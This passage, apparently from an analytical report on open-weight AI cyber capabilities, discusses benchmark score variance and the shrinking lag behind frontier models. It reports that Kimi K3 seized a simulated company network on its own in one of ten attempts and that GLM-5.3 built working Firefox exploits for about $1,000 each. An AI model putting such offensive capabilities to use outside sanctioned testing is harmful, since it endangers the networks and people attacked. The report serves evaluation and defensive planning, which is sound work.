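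The 0.7-point lead on a developer's own test is no evidence of superiority, because the same model's score can vary by more than that between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in one official report and 24% in another, both from July 2026.

A single success can mislead in the same way. A rival's best result doesn't show what its hackers could do routinely, just as a PLA tender doesn't show what its soldiers already have. In its best attempt on the simulation, Kimi K3 took over a company network by itself, but it failed nine times out of ten. Some feats are still impressive enough that a defender should take them seriously. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

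The recent fall in the cyber lag may not continue. The middle of AISI's range for the lag fell from eight months in 2025 to five and a half in mid-2026, and a straight line through those figures would reach zero in about 2028. But Epoch's estimates of the general open-weight lag rose slightly over much the same period. An analyst who assumes that the cyber lag will keep falling could be as wrong as the forecasters who left their two-year estimate unchanged in 2024.
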